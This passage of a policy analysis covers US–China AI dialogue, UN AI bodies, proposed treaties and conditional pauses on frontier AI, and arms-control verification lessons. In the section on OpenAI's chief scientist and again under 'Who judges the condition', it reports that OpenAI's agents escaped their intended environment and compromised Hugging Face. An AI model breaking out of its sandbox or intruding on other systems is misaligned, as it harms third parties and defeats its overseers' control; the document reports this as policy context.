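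The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, or any exchange of testing practices. The two governments appear to have missed their deadline unless they count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

Bessent announced one result the day after the meeting, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first applied it to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

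The word "major" changes the agreement considerably. If a human must take part in every military decision, an army cannot use a drone that chooses its own targets. If a human only has to launch major operations, a general can comply by ordering an offensive and then letting drones select every target. The second version would fit American policy at the CCW in Geneva, where the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week.

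China's account does not confirm either version. In the official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. Beijing may well have accepted one, since it would extend the Lima statement and fit Xi's own language, but it has published no wording that anyone could hold it to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

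### What each government has ruled out

Public statements and conduct reveal some of the limits on these talks.

| Subject | Documented position | How firm it looks |
|---|---|---|
| International control of AI | The United States rejects it | A negotiating red line, repeated by several officials |
| New guardrails | Trump does not want them to cost the United States its lead | A condition, with no stated measure of the lead |
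| Slower development | Trump and Xi have both rebuffed calls for it | A refusal by each leader, with no known agreement to keep it off the agenda |
| Chip export controls | China objects, and the United States keeps tightening them | A grievance that has not stopped the talks |
| The UN's role | China wants it to be the main channel | A preference, since China also talks to Washington directly |
| Human control | Both support it | A shared aim without an agreed definition |

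The American red line is global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". At the Shenzhen summit of Pacific Rim countries in November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would cover national rules too.

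Trump's position on guardrails is less absolute. In September he said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Reuters, he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition rules out restraint by the United States alone, but it is logically compatible with an agreement under which both countries slow down equally, because the United States would then stay ahead.

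China would have a good reason to refuse such an agreement, because equal limits on AI would freeze the American lead, much as Pakistan fears that a fissile material ban would freeze India's lead. This is an inference from China's situation, and Beijing has not publicly demanded the right to catch up first.

Export controls are the most likely subject of a Chinese precondition, but China has not made them one so far. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport two days later, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

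Beijing has been willing to suspend talks with Washington, as in July 2024, when it halted discussions on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Its complaints about AI have been milder. On 16 November a foreign ministry spokesperson was asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. The spokesperson criticised "closed and exclusive" groups but said that the two sides were still in contact about the leaders' meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, in Chinese).

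There is much less evidence for predictions about what either side would accept in a serious negotiation. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs could test the limits of the détente. George Chen, a consultant who spoke to Ng, expects the two governments to build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade. Both views are plausible, but neither identifies a condition that a government has set. The same is true of the suspicion that Washington would lose interest if its lead disappeared. Bessent's remark in May hints at this, though he may only have been reassuring an American audience.

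### What the talks should aim for

Analysts disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. The most ambitious view is that it should lead to mutual constraints. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued for this in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), before the two countries had held any official talks on AI. They drew on the Cold War, when rivals with far worse relations still agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons. They also thought governments should begin before AI was built into their security systems, because limits would be harder to introduce later.

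The history of nuclear negotiations supports only part of that argument. Rivals reached agreements, but usually after years of bargaining and once they had some way to check compliance. The Baruch Plan failed when nuclear technology was new and limits should, on this view, have been easiest to accept. Washington and Beijing also lack an agreed way to verify what happens inside an AI laboratory.

Others would start with crisis management. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The history of their military hotlines shows that such a channel is useless if one side answers only when relations are good. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and the ministry later said that Washington had not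 created the proper atmosphere.

Crisis management is easier to agree on because it leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like. That freedom is also its main weakness, because a call between the two governments can stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only after a model has already done something dangerous.

A third approach focuses on narrow dangers that neither country can use against the other. Joint research might help a rival build better models or expose sensitive information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined these risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They looked for subjects where the risks are lower and judged research on verification and shared protocols to be among the more suitable.

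The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected seems less safe by this standard. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, researchers need detailed knowledge of how someone might build one. They could compare general procedures without sharing that knowledge, but a more useful exchange would reveal more of it.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials find the talks attractive because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Chinese officials could also expect to learn just as much about the United States.

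Work on verification is the strongest candidate for a next step. Neither government would have to accept a limit now, and without verification a promise to slow down would depend on trust that the two countries don't have. But the work takes time, as the test-ban talks showed, and a government that opposes limits can prolong technical talks indefinitely.

### A UN forum for civilian AI

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, in a resolution it adopted without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and each year review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not recommend a rule. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society compare their approaches.

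The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military AI. This avoided a dispute with the armed forces of the major powers, and governments already discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW. But the boundary is hard to draw for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model that finds flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. The panel can study the civilian risks of such a model but not its military use.

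The resolution also kept the Dialogue's output modest. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was designed to end with a summary by its two co-chairs, which governments do not have to negotiate or adopt. Such a summary can record that some participants want prohibitions on dangerous AI, but it does not bind those who disagree or give anyone a mandate to draft a treaty.

The United States objected even to this panel. In September 2025, a month after the resolution passed, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, including American scientists, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because the United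 States objected to the UN being involved at all, a narrower scope or a weaker report would probably not have changed its position.

China takes the opposite position. Its foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance, and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN, because the UN bodies cannot restrict Chinese developers. Their broad membership also helps China present itself as a partner of poorer countries. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, so it evidently does not regard the UN as the only suitable forum.

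### What the omissions gained and cost

| Talks | What is left out | Participation | What is missing as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | All AI except in the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Limits on AI in early warning and military advice |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Limits on development, which both leaders have rejected | The United States and China | Any known duty to slow down, test or disclose |
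| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Military AI and binding results | Open to all UN members, but the United States opposed the panel | Rules for any developer, and scrutiny of military use |

The Lima statement shows the clearest gain from a narrow scope, because leaving out almost every other issue got China to agree. The wider military agreement that Bessent described may be a second step, which would support the view that narrow agreements lead to broader ones. For now, the only account of its content comes from Bessent, an American official.

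The 2026 dialogue left out a slowdown in AI development, but the United States and China probably would not have agreed to one that September. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development. The dialogue's broad mandate to discuss "risks and benefits" also allows either government to raise the subject later.

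The vagueness of the incident channel is harder to justify. Neither government is known to have refused to define an incident, list contacts or set a reporting deadline. None of these steps would slow a developer down or give an international body any power, so they do not conflict with the limits Washington and Beijing have publicly stated. The governments may be working on them privately. If not, they have left out steps they could probably agree on.

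At the UN, limiting the resolution to civilian AI may have helped it pass without a vote, but it did not win American support for the panel. A very large share of states therefore take part, but a much smaller share of frontier AI development happens in countries whose governments support the process. A stronger mandate might have driven some other members, including China, out of the UN bodies without bringing in the United States. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the next G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December 2026. The US government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

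## Proposals for conditional pauses and agreed prohibitions

No government is negotiating limits on frontier AI, so the proposals come from researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the leaders of OpenAI. The proposals differ mainly in what would trigger the prohibition. Some would stop development when a treaty takes effect, others only when an auditor finds a danger or safety work falls behind.

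### A halt from the first day

The most detailed of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one.

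| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The draft would set a low limit on training computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

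Verification would depend on tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a prohibited run on an undeclared cluster of that size would take about two years.

The ban on training would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force, but the parties would have 120 days to locate, list and consolidate their clusters. Prohibition would therefore precede full control by up to four months, a sequence the United States rejected in 1946. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to locate chips beforehand. They also outline a staged version in which the United States and China test their verification methods before accepting limits.

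Better algorithms could defeat a limit on computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and nobody would be monitoring computations of that size. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence. This is probably the hardest provision to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new method. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside research organisations.

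The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each had a veto. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. If it then pursued superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage or bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

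### How a prohibition would end

According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people called in an October 2025 public statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports it. These conditions do not specify who would measure the scientific consensus, or whether a lack of public support in one country would keep the ban in place everywhere.

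*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might choose such conditions. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed lists criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on computation. In the table, accuracy is how well a condition indicates whether the danger has passed.

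| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events, as judged by the state that leaves | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

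The most accurate condition is progress in safety research and preparedness, but somebody has to assess that progress. States could appoint a council of experts, though Finke expects governments to dispute its findings. One government might worry mainly about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and governments as a group might be more or less cautious than the experts. Asking the council narrower technical questions would help, but researchers do not agree on which results would make further development safe.

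Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which the parties would then have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The signatories would need at least enough time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to build one.

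This deferral clause differs from the one in the autonomous weapons talks because the restrictions would already be in force while states argued. The outcome if they fail to agree therefore matters a great deal. Under Finke's plan, extending the limit requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse to extend it. MIRI's treaty has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a higher limit, so either could keep the halt in place. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is would probably find Finke's plan easier to sign.

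### A pause when auditors find a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require states to make a developer pause development if an audit found an unacceptable risk. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to admit auditors from national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The auditors could examine a model's inner workings both at intervals during training and before release.

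Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Unlike some of those proposals, theirs does not exempt an international laboratory, and ideally it would cover military models too.

Nobody can yet test a model well enough to declare it safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

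The burden of proof therefore matters more than the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe two approaches. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If the evidence is unclear, development continues under the first approach and stops under the second. With today's tests, a strict version of the second would amount to an immediate ban on models above the threshold.

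### AI red lines and the deadline of 2026

A narrower approach would prohibit particular uses and behaviours without restricting other AI development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, urged governments to agree on such prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

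With less than a month left, governments are not known to have reached such an agreement. The UN's new bodies on AI cannot negotiate one, and the CCW's latest mandate on autonomous weapons omits the word "prohibitions". The statement on military AI that Bessent attributed to Trump and Xi is perhaps the closest thing to an AI red line since the call, but neither side has published the text.

The campaign gave governments 15 months, about as long as Canada allowed for the landmine treaty, but the governments that met in Ottawa already knew what they wanted to ban. The campaign offered examples, such as self-replicating systems, but deliberately endorsed no particular list, which made the call easier to sign. Governments would still have had to choose the prohibitions and find a way to check each one, which was most of the negotiation.

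### Limits when safety falls behind

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) links such fears to an incident the month before, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development.

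In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink reports that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, favour an international body that could slow frontier development. OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

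Mink objects that Pachocki's plan needs specifics. The limits would apply when safety could not keep pace with development, but a laboratory eager to release a model has an incentive to believe that its safeguards are good enough. Pachocki's essay appeared days after OpenAI launched its Astra model with confident claims about its alignment. Also, if only OpenAI observed the standard, its competitors could continue, which may be why OpenAI's leaders want outside enforcement.

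### Why a long pause becomes harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each can monitor the other, and each might secretly resume development.

The leader's safety depends on how long a cheating follower would need to catch up. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader. The flow of ideas slows as the gap closes, so at the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

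Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. After two years, a follower that starts to cheat has 16 times as much computing power and does its own research four times as fast. The gap in ability has not changed, so the follower catches up in 5.74 months, and the leader has less than half as long as before to discover the cheating and respond.

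Monitoring becomes more expensive when countries have less time to respond to cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, but only 1 if it is caught in time. Cheating therefore no longer has a higher expected payoff than keeping the pause once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5. To keep the chance that high as the available time shrinks, the countries must monitor more intensively. Neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between the payoffs for cooperating and racing.

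| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

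This date depends on many assumptions, and different ones give very different dates. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration rather than estimating them from evidence. Gan also assumes that the proposed pause lasts 36 months, that monitoring never produces a false alarm, that a country that detects cheating can restart development at once, and that the two countries would share control equally after a race. The follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, even though the leader's computing power is growing too.

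| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
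| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. Yet in the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader only temporarily. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a country can use a brief lead to gain something, such as a military advantage.

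Fear of a catastrophe gives governments a reason to pause, but it can also make them unwilling to punish a rival that breaks the agreement. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 80%, double the 40% used to calculate the payoffs. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

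The 18.9-month figure is therefore not useful for estimating how long a real treaty would last. The general mechanism is more convincing, and it favours short pauses. In Gan's example, a pause of less than a year would end before a cheating follower could catch up. Slower growth in computing power would also help, since in Gan's tests that growth and the cost of monitoring affect the figure most. MIRI's treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring, so over a halt of decades it would increasingly depend on its inspectors.

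### Whether to ask for a ban

Advocates who agree on the danger disagree on what to ask governments to do. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes legislation that would be easier to pass, as a stepping stone, from proposals that would address the core problem, and says MIRI has much more to offer on the second kind. MIRI's researchers expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, and want a draft treaty ready for them by then. On this view, asking only for what governments already accept hides how serious the danger is.

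The organisers of the red lines campaign, by contrast, left the word "extinction" out of their call. They said it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Instead they wrote about losing "meaningful human control", which they thought covered most of the same dangers and was more concrete for policymakers. Some supporters also thought that asking governments where to draw the lines would appeal to them more than demanding a ban, which can sound as if the matter is closed.

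Other supporters objected that this silence could make superintelligence seem too outlandish for serious discussion. They also doubted that separate bans on weapons or self-replication would restrain a system far more capable than people. The organisers replied that a ban on self-improving AI would stop development before systems became that capable. But developers already use AI to write code and train models, so negotiators would have to decide how much automation to allow.

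The red lines campaign gained prominent signatories, but they were former leaders, and neither their signatures nor the demand for a ban has brought current governments into a negotiation. Experiments give little support to the idea that a radical agenda makes moderate ones more attractive, though Reagan's zero option shows that a maximal demand can sometimes succeed. OpenAI's leaders moved towards limits in 2026, but the escape of their own agents probably influenced them more than either campaign's wording.

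The two approaches are also more similar than the argument suggests. Scher and colleagues would begin their staged version with what are in effect AI red lines, a joint declaration in which the United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The disagreement is about whether to announce the final aim at the beginning. Announcing it could scare off a government that would have accepted the first stage, but keeping quiet could leave governments thinking that the first stage was enough.

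### Who judges the condition

A conditional pause may be acceptable to a government that refuses to slow down, because nobody has to stop when the treaty begins. Companies accepted a pause of this kind at the Seoul summit, but each could decide for itself when it had crossed its threshold.

| Proposal | What triggers the prohibition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The treaty's entry into force | The United States and China, each with a veto |
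| Superintelligence statement | Its adoption, until scientists and the public are satisfied | Left open |
| Conditional treaty | An auditor's finding of unacceptable risk | National AI safety institutes |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | A use or behaviour on an agreed list | Left to governments |
| Limits favoured by OpenAI's leaders | Safety work fails to keep pace with development | Unsettled: auditors, governments or an international body |

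The more independent the judge, the more likely the proposal is to conflict with the American red line against international control of AI. MIRI's treaty would let a Chinese inspector refuse permission for an American training run. The conditional treaty avoids this by relying on national institutes. But as Scholefield and colleagues note, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. An American agency would then decide whether an American company had to stop, and China would have to accept the result. The two governments would again be arguing about access, as they would over an unconditional pause.

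A conditional pause also tends to stop the leader first, because the most capable models are likely to reach the threshold soonest. In Gan's example, a leader that stops alone loses its lead after a year. This conflicts with Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. Negotiators could require everyone to stop when any model reaches the threshold, but Chinese companies would then have to stop because of an American model, and China would remain behind.

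A conditional pause mostly shifts the dispute from whether to stop to whether the condition for stopping has been met, and who judges that. It avoids a negotiating red line only while governments think the condition is far off or expect to control the judge. Pachocki's warning suggests that an honest judge might soon order a halt. The proposal can still be useful, because officials can discuss tests and access without first agreeing to stop.

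Using an observable event as the trigger could also leave the judge less to decide. Auditors may argue for months over whether a risk is unacceptable, but whether an AI system has broken out of a test and entered another company's computers is a question of fact. OpenAI stopped some of its work after such an event. Finke warns that somebody could stage incidents to keep a limit in place, and that a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Incidents are therefore more useful for deciding when to start a pause than when to end it, and governments would still need to require companies to report them.

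## Whether the lessons of weapons treaties carry over to frontier AI

Governments can argue about what should trigger a pause only if they are willing to discuss one. Both supporters and opponents of including a pause in AI talks can cite the history of weapons treaties.

The case for exclusion is:

1. An agreement on frontier AI needs the leading AI states.
2. Those states will not join talks that include a pause.
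3. Negotiators should therefore exclude a pause.

The case for keeping the option open is:

1. A shallow agreement would not prevent the harm.
2. Options that states exclude at the start seldom return.
3. Negotiators should therefore keep a pause on the agenda.

All four premises could be true at once, in which case talks that exclude a pause would produce an agreement too weak to matter, and talks that include one would produce nothing. The argument for excluding a pause also assumes that the leading states would then accept something useful, while the argument for keeping the option open assumes that they might one day accept a pause.

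### The states an agreement needs

The case that an agreement needs the leading states is much stronger for AI than it was for landmines. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, far below the break-even share in the earlier worked example. Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

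Chinese AI models are closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware would suggest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet on Epoch AI's capability index, where every leading model since 2023 has been American, Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar result from a US government test. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the gap at only 2.7%. Both measures may be right, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. On either measure, the United States would soon lose its lead if it paused without China.

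Even together, the US and Chinese governments could not control all advanced AI, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can download and modify them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models trailed the closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Unlike landmine stockpiles, which a treaty can require states to destroy, copies of a released model cannot all be recalled. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore slow the development of frontier models without removing those already released.

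### Refusing a pause and refusing to talk

AI's commercial value gives governments a reason to refuse limits on it. That reason hardly existed for landmines or biological weapons. Companies' capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Companies could keep selling existing models during a pause in development, but much of that spending is based on the expectation of better ones. The sacrifice would also be uneven, because China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American investors would have more to lose, while China would have to accept staying behind.

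For these reasons, both governments would probably reject a pause today, but they might still attend talks where someone could propose one. The United States went to Oslo in 1997 although the conference was negotiating a total ban on landmines, and the Soviet Union negotiated for two years even though Reagan had proposed the zero option. The nuclear powers boycotted the 2017 talks on a nuclear ban, but they would have had no veto there. A state has less reason to stay away when it can veto the result, as the United States and China both could in talks between them. Trump and Xi have rejected calls for a slowdown, but neither is known to have refused to talk unless a slowdown was kept off the agenda.

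Attending talks achieves little by itself. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. That openness can change with circumstances. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's rise to power is the obvious example from the missile talks. The premise that the leading states "will not join" is therefore a claim about particular leaders at a particular time, and any exclusion of those states could outlast those leaders.

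### Enough monitoring, but not too much

If the leading states did accept a limit, each would have to check that the other was keeping to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating may also reveal secrets that help the monitoring side in a war or an arms race.

In their model, if arming costs nothing, a state keeps its promise not to arm when:

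λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × G ÷ S

Here λ is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice work that has not yet succeeded. G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, and S is the most the other side can offer for compliance. If G is five times S and λ is 10%, monitors must catch at least 44% of unfinished attempts. If λ rises to 15% and nothing else changes, they must catch at least 71%. A technology that lets a cheater succeed faster therefore needs closer monitoring.

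Monitoring access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than that, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman support this with three groups of cases, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He had suspended the programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, which Washington took as proof that he was hiding weapons. In the 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would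 have revealed its weakness. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

The missile talks of the 1980s show that better procedures can ease the problem. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own plants on those terms. The negotiators settled for access to fewer sites. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside.

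The trade-off looks severe for AI because an inspector might have to read a laboratory's code to learn what it is training, and that code is what a rival would most like to copy. Fujimoto and Benz write that researchers have no physical measurement that could detect a model's harmful behaviour in advance. But chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors could measure how much computing power a developer uses more easily than they could judge whether its model is dangerous. That is a reason to define a pause by computing power instead of auditors' findings.

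Some of this monitoring needs no permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and other data to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But outsiders are much worse at tracking smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those two figures is about 16 times Horinger's estimated computing power.

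A government that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would put more effort into evading detection than a smuggler would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evasion. A legal right to inspect suspicious sites may not be enough, since states may be reluctant to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" but that nobody has carried one out.

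### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how widely armies and the economy use it, because inspectors see more secrets when a technology is widely used.

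| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: no agreements |

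Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much about other systems. One of their examples is the failed attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Americans refused but struggled to show how the Soviets could check that the Shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have settled the question, but the Reagan administration later judged that they would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems. Nuclear inspections caused less alarm because reactors are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but not that they would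 learn much else.

The study covers 24 technologies in 29 periods, and Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of them. But they did the coding themselves, and the dead zone contains only five cases. One of these, biotechnology, has a treaty without verification, and they list no proposed limit for another, motor vehicles. The prediction of failure therefore rests mainly on cyber weapons, drones and satellites.

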